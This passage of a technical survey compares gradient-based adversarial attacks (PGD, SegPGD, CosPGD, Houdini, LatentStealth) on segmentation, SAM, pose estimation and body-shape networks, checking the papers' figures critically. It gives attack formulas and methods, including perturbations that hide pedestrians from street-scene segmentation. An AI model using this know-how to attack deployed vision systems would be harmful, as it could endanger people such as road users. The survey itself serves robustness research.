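PGD attacks a segmentation network by following the gradient of the cross-entropy loss averaged over all pixels. This average can rise without causing more errors, because cross-entropy has no upper bound and the loss of an already misclassified pixel can keep growing.

The cross-entropy loss grows fastest at pixels where the network gives the true class a low probability. If that probability is $p$, the derivative of the loss with respect to the true-class score is $p-1$. The pixel's influence on the attack is therefore weighted by $1-p$, which is small when the network is confidently right and close to 1 when it is confidently wrong.

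Suppose four pixels have true-class probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.02, and a single rival class has the remaining probability at each. The network classifies the first two correctly and the last two incorrectly. The table shows how strongly each pixel influences PGD and two attacks that reweight the pixels.

| True-class probability | Prediction | PGD | SegPGD, first round | CosPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
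| 0.95 | correct | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.050 |
| 0.90 | correct | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.099 |
| 0.10 | wrong | 0.90 | 0 | 0.099 |
| 0.02 | wrong | 0.98 | 0 | 0.020 |
| Share from wrong pixels | | 93% | 0% | 44% |

Under PGD, 93% of the gradient weight comes from pixels that are already misclassified. This weakens the attack when attacking the correct pixels requires the opposite change. Suppose that raising a colour value hurts the true class at the two correct pixels and helps it equally at the two wrong ones. The gradient for that value is 0.05 + 0.10 − 0.90 − 0.98 = −1.73, so PGD lowers the value. This pushes the two wrong pixels further into error and makes the two correct ones harder to misclassify.

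Gu and colleagues separate the two groups in the loss. With $N$ pixels in the image and $L_i$ for the cross-entropy at pixel $i$, their attack, SegPGD, maximises

$$\frac{1-\lambda}{N}\sum_{i\,\text{correct}}L_i+\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i\,\text{wrong}}L_i,\qquad \lambda(t)=\frac{t-1}{2T},$$

where $t$ is the current round and $T$ the total number of rounds. The weight λ is zero in the first round and rises towards one half, at which point the loss treats all pixels alike. In the example, the first-round gradient is +0.15, so SegPGD raises the colour value and attacks the two correct pixels.

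If λ stays at zero throughout, roughly as in DAG, the attack ignores every pixel that is already misclassified. Later steps change the image around those pixels, and some return to their true class. Gu and colleagues, who describe DAG as roughly this special case, found that increasing λ during the attack worked better than keeping it at zero or any other fixed value they tried. The exact shape of the increase made little difference.

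But increasing λ brings the original problem back. If the four probabilities did not change, the gradient in the example would turn negative again after about 15% of the rounds.

CosPGD replaces the two groups with a continuous weight. Agnihotri and colleagues multiply each pixel's loss by the cosine of the angle between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, written as a vector with 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. For a pixel with class probabilities $p_c$ and true class $y$, the weight works out as

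$$w=\frac{p_y}{\sqrt{\sum_c p_c^2}} .$$

The four pixels get weights of 0.999, 0.994, 0.110 and 0.020. With the weights held fixed during a step, the strength of each pixel's pull is $w(1-p_y)$, as listed in the last column of the table. The pixels with $p_y$ of 0.9 and 0.1 now count equally, and a pixel at 0.5 would count most, so the attack concentrates on decisions that are close to changing in either direction. The gradient for the disputed colour value is +0.03, so CosPGD raises that value without a schedule.

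The published formula differentiates the weight as well as the loss. In this two-class example, their product peaks at a true-class probability of about 0.41, so maximising it would keep a pixel just on the wrong side of the decision boundary instead of pushing it deeper into error. This would leave more of the perturbation budget for other pixels.

Agnihotri and colleagues compared the three attacks on PASCAL VOC with a budget of 8 grey levels and steps of about 2.5. Without an attack, both networks score between 76% and 77%. The entries are mIoU in per cent after the given number of rounds.

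| Network and attack | 3 rounds | 10 rounds | 40 rounds | 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3, PGD | 10.69 | 7.02 | 6.79 | 7.01 |
| DeepLabV3, SegPGD | 6.76 | 3.84 | 2.69 | 2.15 |
| DeepLabV3, CosPGD | 4.44 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.005 |
| PSPNet, PGD | 13.79 | 5.44 | 3.80 | 3.72 |
| PSPNet, SegPGD | 9.19 | 2.72 | 1.30 | 0.83 |
| PSPNet, CosPGD | 7.03 | 0.41 | 0.005 | 0.0002 |

On DeepLabV3, PGD made no progress between round 10 and round 100, which fits the account of wasted effort. In an example that Agnihotri and colleagues show, PGD and SegPGD make the network label most of the picture as one class that is present in it, so the region where that class belongs stays correctly labelled. Only CosPGD changes the labels in that region too. The extra weighting adds little time. In their timing of a third network, 40 rounds took 163 minutes with SegPGD and 165 with CosPGD.

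The practical difference is smaller than the table may suggest, because a segmentation with an mIoU of 7% is already useless for most purposes. The choice of attack matters more for ranking networks, but Agnihotri and colleagues overstate their case here. They write that CosPGD correctly identifies DeepLabV3 as more robust than PSPNet even after a few rounds. Their own figures for CosPGD show PSPNet ahead after three rounds (7.03% against 4.44%) and after five. DeepLabV3 is ahead after ten, when both networks score below 1%. Under SegPGD, DeepLabV3 is already ahead after five.

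The attacks also work on newer architectures and with smaller budgets. SegFormer, a transformer-based segmentation network, scored 0.82% on ADE20K, a dataset with 150 classes, after ten rounds of PGD and 0.00% after ten rounds of CosPGD. With a budget of 2 grey levels, the score after 100 rounds was 3.3% for PGD, 2.2% for SegPGD and 1.4% for CosPGD.

In *Uncertainty-weighted Loss Functions for Improved Adversarial Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, Maag and Fischer (2023) use a different weighting based on the same reasoning. They give more weight to pixels where the network is uncertain and drop a pixel only once the network is at least 75% sure of a wrong class. In the four-pixel example, both wrong pixels would drop out. A pixel that falls back below 75% rejoins the loss, which guards against the relapses that led Gu and colleagues to their schedule. Maag and Fischer tried four measures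 of uncertainty and found little difference between them, with a slight advantage for entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes.

### Which findings survive a stronger attack

Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017) published the first broad comparison of segmentation architectures, *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, before SegPGD and CosPGD appeared. They tested eight designs on PASCAL VOC and on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes filmed from a car, with budgets from 0.25 to 32. They scored each network by its IoU ratio, the IoU under attack divided by the IoU on unaltered images.

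Even a perturbation budget of 0.25 lowered every network's score by at least 9%, although rounding to whole grey levels would usually erase so small a change. The main multi-step attack targeted the class with the lowest predicted probability at each pixel. It used Kurakin and colleagues' rule to set the number of iterations, which gives only ten at a budget of 8.

Their best-known result is that networks built on ResNet, which has residual connections that carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output, withstood the attacks better than those built on VGG, which has none. In the multi-step attack with a budget of 8, FCN kept 26.4% of its score with a ResNet backbone and 15.2% with a VGG backbone. Network size mattered less than residual connections. E-Net, which has residual connections and takes up 1.5 megabytes, was often about as robust as Dilated-Net, a VGG-based network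 more than 300 times larger.

The PSPNet and DeepLabV3 models in the CosPGD experiments also have ResNet backbones, and the accuracy of both fell to practically zero. Residual connections therefore do not protect a network from a determined attacker with full access to it. They may still slow an attack down, but testing this would require running the stronger attacks on matched pairs of networks with and without the connections. Agnihotri and colleagues tested no VGG networks, which lack residual connections.

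Arnab and colleagues found that the most robust network was a version of DeepLab v2 that processes the image at 50%, 75% and 100% of its size and keeps the most confident prediction at each pixel. Perturbations computed at one scale work poorly at others. When the multi-step attack computed a perturbation at half size, the network kept 100% of its score at full size.

However, an attacker with full access can compute the gradient through all three scales at once, and the multiscale network's advantage then depends on the attack. After a single step with a budget of 8, the multiscale network kept 53.1% of its score and the full-size version kept 37.7%. After ten rounds, the figures were 21.5% and 15.5%, so the lead had shrunk from 15 points to 6 under what was still a fairly short attack. Arnab and colleagues nevertheless recommended such networks for safety-critical uses because of their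 "inherent robustness", but their evidence shows at most that the multiscale network is the better of two weak options.

They concluded more firmly that conditional random fields (CRFs), which smooth the output by encouraging nearby pixels of similar colour to share a label, give limited protection. CRF-RNN, which adds a CRF to an FCN, withstood untargeted attacks better than the plain FCN, but this advantage disappeared when the attack aimed at the least likely class. Stronger smoothing did not increase the protection, although it might be expected to, since perturbations look like fine-grained noise. Perturbations computed on the plain FCN also damaged CRF-RNN more than perturbations computed on CRF-RNN itself.

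Arnab and colleagues identify this as gradient masking and attribute it to the network's confidence. CRF-RNN gave its predicted class a probability of 99.1% on average, compared with 95.2% for the FCN, and a confident correct prediction has a tiny loss gradient. The sign step ignores the gradient's overall size, so a uniform reduction should barely weaken the attack. But the four-pixel example suggests why confidence could still matter. A correct pixel at 99.1% has a loss gradient of size 0.009 with respect to its class score, so even a few misclassified pixels can outweigh many correct ones.

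Random changes to the input also gave temporary protection. Under the ordinary multi-step attack, the multiscale network had an IoU of 15.5%. Recompressing the altered image as a JPEG raised this to 47.7%, and blurring it raised the score to 43.5%. Arnab and colleagues then included the transformation in the attack by averaging the gradient over ten random versions of it in each round. JPEG compression has no useful derivative, so they computed the gradient as if it left the image unchanged. The scores dropped to 19.7% and 18.4% respectively, so most of the protection had depended on the attacker not knowing about the transformation.

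They also observed that single-step attacks seemed to beat multi-step ones on Cityscapes at large budgets, and suspected that a property of the dataset was responsible. This observation does not hold in general. Gu and colleagues used untargeted PGD with a budget of 8 and found a large difference in the opposite direction. FGSM reduced PSPNet's mIoU on Cityscapes to 43.8%, while PGD reduced it to 0.96% after 10 iterations and 0.27% after 100.

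Arnab and colleagues reported that multi-step perturbations rarely transfer between segmentation networks. A perturbation made on DeepLab v2 left an FCN with 80% of its score, although both had ResNet backbones. In contrast, Agnihotri and colleagues reduced PSPNet to 4.58% with 20 steps of PGD on DeepLabV3, almost as low as the 4.48% from attacking PSPNet directly. The earlier attack was designed to push predictions toward the least likely class and the later one to cause any error, which probably explains part of the gap. Transfer between DeepLabV3 and PSPNet may also be unusually easy because both have ResNet-50 backbones.

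### Choosing the false scene

An attacker may want a segmentation that is wrong but believable. In a self-driving car, a segmentation that leaves out the people in a street could be more dangerous than one that is obviously broken. A targeted attack of this kind needs a target label for every pixel, and researchers have constructed these targets in several ways.

In *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Image Segmentation*, Fischer, Kumar and colleagues (2017) adapted existing attacks on classifiers to remove one class from the output. They report imperceptible perturbations that hide almost all pixels of that class and leave the other classes nearly unchanged. Removing pedestrians, for example, may change only a small part of the output, but the attack must move each pedestrian pixel to another class chosen by the attacker while keeping the predicted class of every other pixel the same.

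To remove a class from the segmentation, the attacker builds a target from the network's own prediction. Pixels outside the unwanted class keep their predicted labels, and each pixel inside it takes the label of the nearest pixel outside. A pedestrian, for example, is relabeled as the surrounding road or pavement. Maag and Fischer call this the dynamic nearest neighbor method because the target changes with every image. The attacker can instead use a static target, which is a single segmentation imposed on every image.

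Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, pursued both targets with universal perturbations. The attacker looks for a pattern $\xi$ that works on average over $m$ training images:

$$\min_{\xi}\ \frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}J\big(x_k+\xi,\,y_k^{\text{target}}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |\xi_j|\le\epsilon .$$

For the static target, every $y_k^{\text{target}}$ is the same segmentation of an ordinary street. For the pedestrian target, each is the network's prediction with the people removed. The pedestrian target is harder in one respect, because the fixed pattern has to remove pedestrians from the prediction wherever they stand.

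They computed the patterns for an FCN on Cityscapes with a budget of 10, then added them unchanged to images from CamVid, a different collection of street scenes. The static pattern changed 78% of the pixels to the label the attacker had chosen. The pedestrian pattern hid 84.5% of pedestrian pixels and preserved 79.6% of the background. These rates are high for patterns computed without the CamVid images, but the remaining pedestrian pixels and altered background would leave visible errors in many of the predicted segmentations.

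The attacker's control over the output did not transfer to a different network. When Metzen and colleagues added the static pattern to Cityscapes images for PSPNet, the overlap between PSPNet's output and the true segmentation fell from 75.8% to 8.8%, but the overlap with the attacker's chosen scene was only 9.5%.

An attack that computes a separate perturbation for each image can make a network output boundaries unrelated to the objects in the scene. In *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation* (2018), Xiao, Deng and colleagues made two families of networks, DRN and DLA, segment street scenes into the outline of Hello Kitty. Their other targets included a single flat colour, the text "ECCV 2018" and a real scene without cars. For another target, they shifted every class number by a constant, which keeps the shapes but changes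 their labels, much as DAG does.

Targeted attacks can also waste effort on pixels that already match the target. CosPGD therefore reverses its untargeted weighting and weights each pixel's loss by one minus the cosine similarity between the prediction and the target, so pixels where the two agree count least.

### Models that take prompts

The networks discussed so far assign each pixel to one of a fixed list of classes. The Segment Anything Model (SAM), which Meta released in 2023, instead takes an image and a prompt, such as a point or a box, and outlines the object at that place without naming it. An attacker therefore has no true class whose probability they could lower, and needs a different loss.

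SAM computes a score for each pixel and includes the pixel in the mask if the score is above a threshold, which can be set to zero. An attacker with access to the weights can therefore differentiate the scores directly. Write $s_i(x,q)$ for the score of pixel $i$ under prompt $q$, and $m_q$ for the mask that SAM returns on the unaltered image. To make the object disappear, the attacker can solve

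$$\min_{\delta}\ \sum_q\sum_{i\in m_q}\max\big(s_i(x+\delta,q),\,-\tau\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |\delta_j|\le\epsilon ,$$

with a small positive τ. Once a pixel's score falls below −τ, it stops contributing to the gradient. This floor saves the effort that cross-entropy wastes on lost pixels, and the pixel starts to count again if its score climbs back. To add false regions instead, the attacker would raise the scores outside the mask.

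The attack sums over prompts because a perturbation that removes a cow when the user clicks on its head may fail when the user clicks on its flank or draws a box. Fixed-class networks do not have this difficulty. An attacker who can't predict the prompt has to find one perturbation that works for many, much as a universal perturbation has to work for many images. However, SAM processes the image once and reuses the resulting features for every prompt, so an attack that distorts those features could affect all the prompts together.

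Agnihotri and colleagues also ran a small test of CosPGD on SAM, using gradients from DeepLabV3 instead of SAM itself. They ran 100 rounds against DeepLabV3 with a budget of 8 and gave the altered photographs to SAM. Of the three cases they show, SAM no longer outlined a cow in one, missed a road in another, and split a cyclist's thigh into unnatural pieces in the third. SegPGD perturbations caused none of these failures.

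Three randomly chosen photographs are too few to show how often this happens, and Agnihotri and colleagues say a score would be invalid here. SAM's masks carry no class labels and often follow finer parts than the reference segmentation. One could instead measure how much each mask differs from the one SAM produced for the same prompt before the attack, which requires no class labels or human reference.

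## Attacks on human pose estimation

A pose network makes far fewer predictions than a segmentation network. MPII, a common benchmark of photographs of people, labels up to 16 joints per person. An attacker brings PCKh to zero by moving every predicted joint more than half a head size from its true position.

The route from the pixels to a joint depends on the network's design. In a direct regression network, backpropagation can differentiate a joint's predicted coordinates $(\hat u,\hat v)$. With $(u,v)$ for the true position and the squared error as the loss, the input gradient is

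$$2(\hat u-u)\,\nabla_x\hat u+2(\hat v-v)\,\nabla_x\hat v .$$

The attack pushes each predicted coordinate further from its true value, in proportion to its error. If a head measures 40 pixels, PCKh counts a joint as missed once it is more than 20 pixels off. A joint that is 40 pixels off is therefore already missed, but the attack still gives it ten times the weight of one that is 4 pixels off.

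In a heatmap network, a small change to a map usually leaves its highest cell where it was, so the predicted position has a zero derivative, as does PCKh. An attack can instead use the gradient of the training loss, commonly the squared error summed over all cells, but this loss can grow without moving a peak. If the network correctly predicts a bump of height 1 with a standard deviation of one cell, erasing it and drawing an identical bump elsewhere moves the joint and adds about 6.3 to the loss. Raising 1,000 empty cells by 0.1 each adds more to the loss, 10, without moving the joint.

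### Houdini's gradient and its test

With $m=s(y)-s(\hat y)$ for the margin between the true output and a wrong one, the probability factor in the Houdini loss of Cisse and colleagues is

$$P(\gamma>m)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\int_m^{\infty}e^{-v^2/2}\,dv ,$$

and its derivative with respect to $m$ is $-e^{-m^2/2}/\sqrt{2\pi}$. The error $\ell(\hat y,y)$ compares two fixed outputs, so it acts as a constant. The chain rule then gives

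$$\nabla_x \ell_H=\ell(\hat y,y)\,\frac{e^{-m^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\big[\nabla_x s(\hat y)-\nabla_x s(y)\big].$$

A step along this gradient raises the score of the wrong output and lowers the score of the true one. But on an unaltered image, the network's prediction is often the true output, so the error and the gradient are both zero. Cisse and colleagues therefore choose a wrong $\hat y$ by taking, for each joint, the highest-scoring location more than half a head size from the true one. This is the easiest mistake that PCKh would count.

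The exponential factor gives more weight to joints with a small margin. A joint with a margin of 3 gets about a ninetieth of the weight of a joint at the boundary. This weighting has little effect on many heatmaps. If the scores lie between 0 and 1, no margin exceeds 1, and the factor varies only between 0.40 and 0.24. Houdini then behaves much like a plain margin loss, and its advantage over the squared error probably comes from comparing only the two cells that determine the joint's predicted position.

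Cisse and colleagues tested the Houdini loss on 3,000 MPII validation images by attacking a stacked Hourglass network, which repeatedly shrinks and enlarges its feature maps to predict heatmaps. Each step followed the gradient scaled to a fixed length of 0.1. The attack reduced PCKh to zero after about 100 iterations with Houdini, but had not done so after 300 with the mean squared error used in training.

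The ordinary loss also needed a larger perturbation than Houdini. Lowering PCKh to 50% took a root-mean-square change of 0.0048 with the ordinary loss (about 1.2 grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1) and 0.0037 with Houdini. By the end of the attacks, the changes were 0.0093 and 0.0048 respectively.

Even at a PCKh of zero, many of the false poses looked plausible, with left and right limbs swapped or joints taken from several people.

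Cisse and colleagues also paired images and made the network predict each person's pose on the other's photograph, even when one person was standing and the other lying down. Houdini's advantage over the training loss almost disappeared in this test, with changes of 0.0049 for Houdini and 0.0050 for the training loss at the halfway point. The training loss may do so well because, when computed for a chosen pose, it already rewards a peak at the chosen location.

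### One step, ten steps and a hundred

Shah and colleagues used only ordinary training losses, stepping along the sign of the gradient within a fixed perturbation budget. They attacked six networks on MPII. DeepPose, rebuilt with a ResNet-34 backbone, regresses coordinates. The other five predict heatmaps: Hourglass networks with two and eight stacks, an Hourglass with an attention mechanism, a chained network that predicts the joints one after another, and DLCM, which also learns to predict bones and larger body parts. Because the networks differ in accuracy on ordinary images, Shah and colleagues report each network's PCKh under attack as a share of its original PCKh.

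A single-step attack was surprisingly weak. At a budget of 8, the least affected model kept about 75% of its PCKh after one step and about 20% after ten. After 100 steps, every model was below 5%.

The designs also differed in robustness to the ten-step attack. DLCM kept 21.6%, the Hourglass networks 18.5% with eight stacks and 15.6% with two, and DeepPose 6.8%. To isolate the effect of the output, Shah and colleagues trained a heatmap network on the same kind of backbone as DeepPose. It kept 17.3% even without the ImageNet pre-training that DeepPose had. That pre-training made another version of the heatmap network more robust.

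They recommend moving away from direct regression based on this evidence, but their own explanation weakens the case. They suggest that the regression loss translates directly into PCKh, while the heatmap loss is less closely tied to it. If so, part of the gap arises because the heatmap loss guides the attack poorly, and a loss such as Houdini could narrow it. More steps with the ordinary loss already brought both designs below 5%.

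The ranking also depends on where the attacker applies the loss. Each stack of an Hourglass network outputs its own heatmaps, and the next stack refines them. In a 20-step targeted attack, summing the losses from all stacks worked better than using only the last stack's loss. The share of joints predicted at the attacker's chosen positions rose from 66.3% to 80.5% with two stacks, and from 60.5% to 73.0% with eight. This made the two-stack network more vulnerable than DeepPose and the chained network, which had been the two most vulnerable.

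### Vulnerable joints and chosen poses

Some joints are much easier to move than others. The table averages the six networks under iterative attacks.

| Joint | Share of original PCKh kept, untargeted attack | Share placed at the chosen position, targeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Hip | 3.1% | 82.0% |
| Ankle | 4.8% | 56.0% |
| Knee | 5.5% | 63.6% |
| Wrist | 12.2% | 51.5% |
| Elbow | 12.8% | 62.1% |
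| Shoulder | 20.0% | 68.9% |
| Head | 23.6% | 52.0% |
| Neck | 35.4% | 69.4% |

Shah and colleagues attribute the robustness of head and neck predictions to the training images, which they cropped around the person so that the head is nearly always in a similar place. That may be right for the head, but it does not explain why hip predictions are the easiest to shift, since hips move less within such a crop than wrists do.

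Pose estimation has no equivalent of the least likely class that an attacker can target in classification, so Shah and colleagues chose a random pose from those in the validation set that would score a PCKh of zero for the image. Reaching this target took more steps than an untargeted attack, each about a third of the size that worked best for untargeted attacks. After 100 steps at a budget of 8, about 90% of the predicted joints were at the target positions.

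The false peaks in altered heatmaps have nearly the same shape as genuine ones, although in targeted attacks a heatmap often contains two peaks, one at the true joint and one at the position the attacker chose. Shah and colleagues measured how far the heatmaps diverged from an ideal peak and found average divergences of 0.0010 for targeted attacks, 0.0009 for untargeted attacks and 0.0006 for unaltered images. They concluded that peak shape could not reliably reveal an attack. Checking for a second peak might catch some targeted attacks, but they did not test this.

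### Universal perturbations that resemble limbs

To build a universal perturbation, Shah and colleagues went through the training images in batches of 16 and added a small sign step to one shared pattern $u$ each time:

$$u\leftarrow u+\tfrac{\epsilon}{200}\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{x}J(x,y)\big).$$

At a budget of 16, twice that used in most of the experiments, universal perturbations reduced the networks' PCKh to an average of 9.9% of its original value on images not used to make them. Perturbations computed separately for each image reduced it to about 8%. Universal perturbations made from 2,500 images, a tenth of the training set, still reduced it to 18%.

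When their contrast is increased, the patterns for heatmap networks show arms, legs, heads and shoulders scattered over the picture. A heatmap network searches the whole image for things that look like a wrist or a knee, and the pattern contains many of them. The false skeletons often look alike from one photograph to the next and follow a figure in the pattern, although the attack did not target a particular pose. The pattern for DeepPose shows no body parts, perhaps because DeepPose regresses coordinates directly and has no heatmap in which false joints could appear.

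A test by Shah and colleagues supports this reading. Perturbations made for one image left the networks with 5–10% of their PCKh, but with 70–75% when they flipped the perturbations left to right. Flipping a universal pattern did not weaken it. A mirrored arm still looks like an arm, whereas a perturbation made for one image depends on exact alignment with that image.

The patterns also lower the accuracy of networks they were not made for, though much less. The entries below show the share of PCKh retained at a budget of 16.

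| Attacked network | Pattern from 8-stack Hourglass | From DLCM | From chained network | From DeepPose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-stack Hourglass | 8.9% | 56.6% | 63.2% | 86.7% |
| 2-stack Hourglass | 52.0% | 70.1% | 51.6% | 88.6% |
| DLCM | 46.8% | 12.8% | 67.4% | 84.9% |
| Chained network | 77.7% | 81.2% | 11.0% | 75.4% |
| DeepPose | 74.2% | 75.0% | 42.0% | 2.8% |

Patterns transfer best between networks with similar architectures. DLCM is built from Hourglass stacks, and the pattern from the eight-stack Hourglass more than halves DLCM's score. A shared backbone alone does not guarantee transfer, however. The chained network and DeepPose both use ResNet-34, but the chained network's pattern cuts DeepPose's score to 42%, while DeepPose's pattern leaves the chained network at 75%. On average, a pattern lowers the score of a network it was not made for by 30–40%. Shah and colleagues say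 that this easily renders pose systems useless, but that is an overstatement, because the networks still correctly place well over half of the joints they normally would.

### Several people and a third dimension

With several people in the picture, a network also has to decide how many there are. Bottom-up systems find all the joints in the image at once and then group them into people. Top-down systems first run a person detector and then estimate a pose inside each box. For both, COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, uses object keypoint similarity (OKS), which gives a joint at distance $d$ from its true position a score of

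$$e^{-d^2/(2s^2k^2)} ,$$

where $s$ is the size of the person and $k$ a constant for the type of joint. Unlike PCKh, this score falls smoothly, so it has a gradient with respect to the predicted position. It is nearly flat for joints that are almost right or far off, and it changes fastest at $d=sk$.

Shah and colleagues attacked a bottom-up system, HigherHRNet, and a top-down system built on the related HRNet, using 1,000 COCO images. After ten steps at a budget of 8, the bottom-up system kept 0.65% of its average precision and the top-down system kept 7%. The top-down figure understates the vulnerability because they attacked only the detector, as cropping and resizing the boxes blocks the gradient from the pose network to the image. The attack raised the bottom-up system's detections from about two people per image to 119, since its design doesn't limit how many keypoints, such as noses,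 it can find. In one example, both systems drew human skeletons on giraffes.

Another target was a network that regresses depth directly on top of two-dimensional joints. Ten attack steps against the depth branch raised the average joint error from 60 to 360 millimetres, which is within the range of 300 to 400 millimetres for a network with random weights.

### Comparison with segmentation

Shah and colleagues conclude that pose estimation is more robust than segmentation. They compare a drop of about 30% in PCKh after one step with a drop of about 80% in IoU in the experiments of Arnab and colleagues.

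IoU penalizes small position errors more than PCKh does. Suppose a predicted arm 20 pixels wide lies 10 pixels to one side of the true arm. The overlap is 10 pixels wide and the union 30, so the IoU is 0.33. A wrist that is 10 pixels off counts as correct under PCKh if the head measures 40 pixels. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that PCKh is more lenient, but attribute part of the difference to the multi-scale processing in Hourglass networks.

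The gap disappears with more steps. After ten steps at a budget of 8, the pose networks named above kept between 7% and 22% of their score, and the segmentation network PSPNet kept 7% in Gu and colleagues' experiments. After 100 steps of ordinary PGD, PSPNet kept about 5% and DeepLabV3 about 9%, while every pose model was below 5%. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that a single sign step damages PCKh less than IoU.

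### Why ordinary losses were enough

The hundred-step result seems to contradict the Houdini study, in which an attack using the ordinary loss was still incomplete after 300 iterations on the same family of networks. However, the attacks differed in several ways.

Their step sizes differed greatly. In each step, Shah and colleagues changed every pixel value by a third to a half of the budget, or about 3 to 4 grey levels for a budget of 8. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, such a step has a Euclidean length of about 5 to 7 in a 256 by 256 colour image, the usual input of an Hourglass network. Cisse and colleagues took steps of length 0.1. If they measured length in the same way, each of Shah and colleagues' sign steps was at least 45 times as long.

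The attacks also changed the image by different amounts. Sign steps tend to use much of a budget of 8, while the squared-error attack in the Houdini study ended with a root-mean-square change of at most 2.4 grey levels. The stopping points differed as well. Shah and colleagues count a network as broken when it keeps 4% of its PCKh, but an attack that aims for a PCKh of exactly zero would still be unfinished at that point.

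So the two results are compatible. With an ordinary loss, some of the perturbation goes into changes that don't move any predicted joint, but the attack can still succeed if the perturbation is allowed to be large enough. Houdini matters more when the perturbation has to be very small. Neither study tested both losses with both kinds of step, so the results don't show how much of the difference comes from the loss and how much from the step.

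Later comparisons disagree about which attack is stronger. In the examples in *Local imperceptible adversarial attacks against human pose estimation networks* (2023), PGD always fooled HigherHRNet, while the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change, sometimes failed. That fits the explanation based on perturbation size. But *Imperceptible Local Adversarial Attacks on Human Pose Estimation* reports a new method that beat repeated sign steps by 15.4% and Carlini–Wagner by 2.8%, measured by the drop in correct joints on COCO, so Carlini–Wagner was the stronger of the two older attacks there.

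### Body-shape models and transformers

Newer attacks target models that reconstruct a whole body from one photograph. These models output the rotations of 53 joints, ten numbers for body shape and ten for facial expression. A standard body model converts these values into a three-dimensional surface that can drive an avatar. Researchers measure the error in millimetres. The best known of these models, SMPLer-X, uses vision transformers of four sizes, from S to H.

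Li, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Hidden Vulnerabilities in Digital Human Generation via Adversarial Attacks*, presented what they describe as the first attack on such models. Their Tangible Attack (TBA) generates noise with two networks and refines it with PGD, using gradients from SMPLer-X-H. On UBody, a collection of upper-body images, TBA raised that model's average surface error from 41.2 to 58.1 millimetres, compared with 64.3 for a single FGSM step. But TBA transferred better to the smallest SMPLer-X model, where its perturbations raised the error by 38%, compared with 4% for those from FGSM.

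Li, Jin and colleagues also say that random noise changes the error by 1% or less, but in their own table the strongest noise raised the surface error by 14%, to 47.2 millimetres. TBA is not an imperceptible attack, as a later measurement found changes of almost half the pixel range.

That measurement comes from *LatentStealth* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2025), which describes an attack designed to be less visible. The attack encodes the photograph with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a code and decodes it again, and adds a little random noise to the code before decoding. The difference between the decoded picture and the original is the starting perturbation. Three gradient updates to the pixels then push the predicted body away from the prediction for the original photograph. A penalty discourages large pixel changes, and each value can change by at most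 0.05, or about 13 grey levels.

With this kind of loss, the attack cannot start at the photograph itself. Write $F(x)$ for the predicted body parameters and $D$ for the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the pixels of the altered image. Leaving out the penalty, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\delta\,\lVert F(x+\delta)-F(x)\rVert_2^2=2D^{\top}\big(F(x+\delta)-F(x)\big),$$

which is zero at δ = 0. Some initial disturbance has to break the tie, and here the autoencoder supplies it.

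The table gives the average surface error, in millimetres, that Li, Geng and colleagues report on UBody. PGD ran for 20 rounds. OSX and Hand4Whole are other body-shape models.

| Model | Unaltered | FGSM | PGD | TBA | LatentStealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMPLer-X-S | 57.2 | 82.4 | 78.0 | 81.5 | 98.2 |
| SMPLer-X-H | 41.2 | 57.8 | 60.1 | 58.1 | 88.6 |
| OSX | 86.4 | 104.5 | 97.9 | 97.3 | 134.4 |
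| Hand4Whole | 93.8 | 93.8 | 93.9 | 104.3 | 128.6 |

LatentStealth raised the error by a larger percentage on the largest SMPLer-X transformer (115%) than on the smallest (72%), although the largest remained more accurate under attack.

The comparison with older attacks may be unreliable. FGSM and PGD had almost no effect on Hand4Whole, and on a second dataset they left its error unchanged to the last reported digit. An attack stuck at a zero gradient would produce this result, but the paper doesn't explain it. If these baselines did not run properly, LatentStealth's lead over them is weak evidence that it is the stronger attack.

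One experiment tested the method on SMPLer-X-H with parts removed. Adding noise to the autoencoder's code without gradient updates raised the error to 47.7 millimetres, and gradient updates starting from random pixel noise raised it to 63.4, while the full method raised it to 88.6. The amount of noise in the code hardly mattered, possibly because the autoencoder's imperfect copy of the photograph supplied most of the starting perturbation.

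LatentStealth is a white-box attack, although Li, Geng and colleagues describe an attacker who sees only the model's outputs and needs just three queries. Their algorithm uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which requires backpropagation through the model under attack. Three outputs are too few to usefully estimate a gradient with so many entries. The results therefore do not show that an outsider could disrupt a commercial avatar service.

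An attack that uses no gradients at all achieves much less. In *A Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Human Pose Estimation and Keypoint-Based Action Recognition*, Mroczek and Kepski (2026) tried random changes to video frames and kept those that moved the predicted pose furthest, with a limit of 10 grey levels and up to 902 queries per frame. Average OKS fell by 0.08 to 0.15 on four pose systems. For a top-down system with a ResNet-50 backbone, it fell from 0.74 to 0.60, while random noise with the same number of queries lowered it to 0.69. When Mroczek and Kepski gave the pose network the person boxes from the unaltered frames, the drop shrank from 0.132 to 0.054, so more than half of it came from the person detector.

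## Attacks on edge detection

Cosgrove and Yuille (2019) found in *Adversarial Examples for Edge Detection* that small perturbations also fool HED, a neural network that detects edges. Edge detection needs little knowledge of objects. A sharp change in brightness between neighbouring pixels is often enough to mark an outline, and engineers built detectors on that principle decades before neural networks took over the task. The finding therefore suggests that the vulnerability of vision networks does not come only from the complicated judgements needed to recognise a sled dog or a left wrist.

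Edge detection involves more than finding brightness changes, because the people who draw the reference outlines have to judge which changes in a photograph matter. On BSDS500, a collection of 500 photographs with such outlines, the hand-designed Canny detector has an ODS F-score of 0.600, while people score about 0.80 when their outlines are compared with one another's. Part of the difference comes from context that a purely local detector does not use.

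### How HED finds edges

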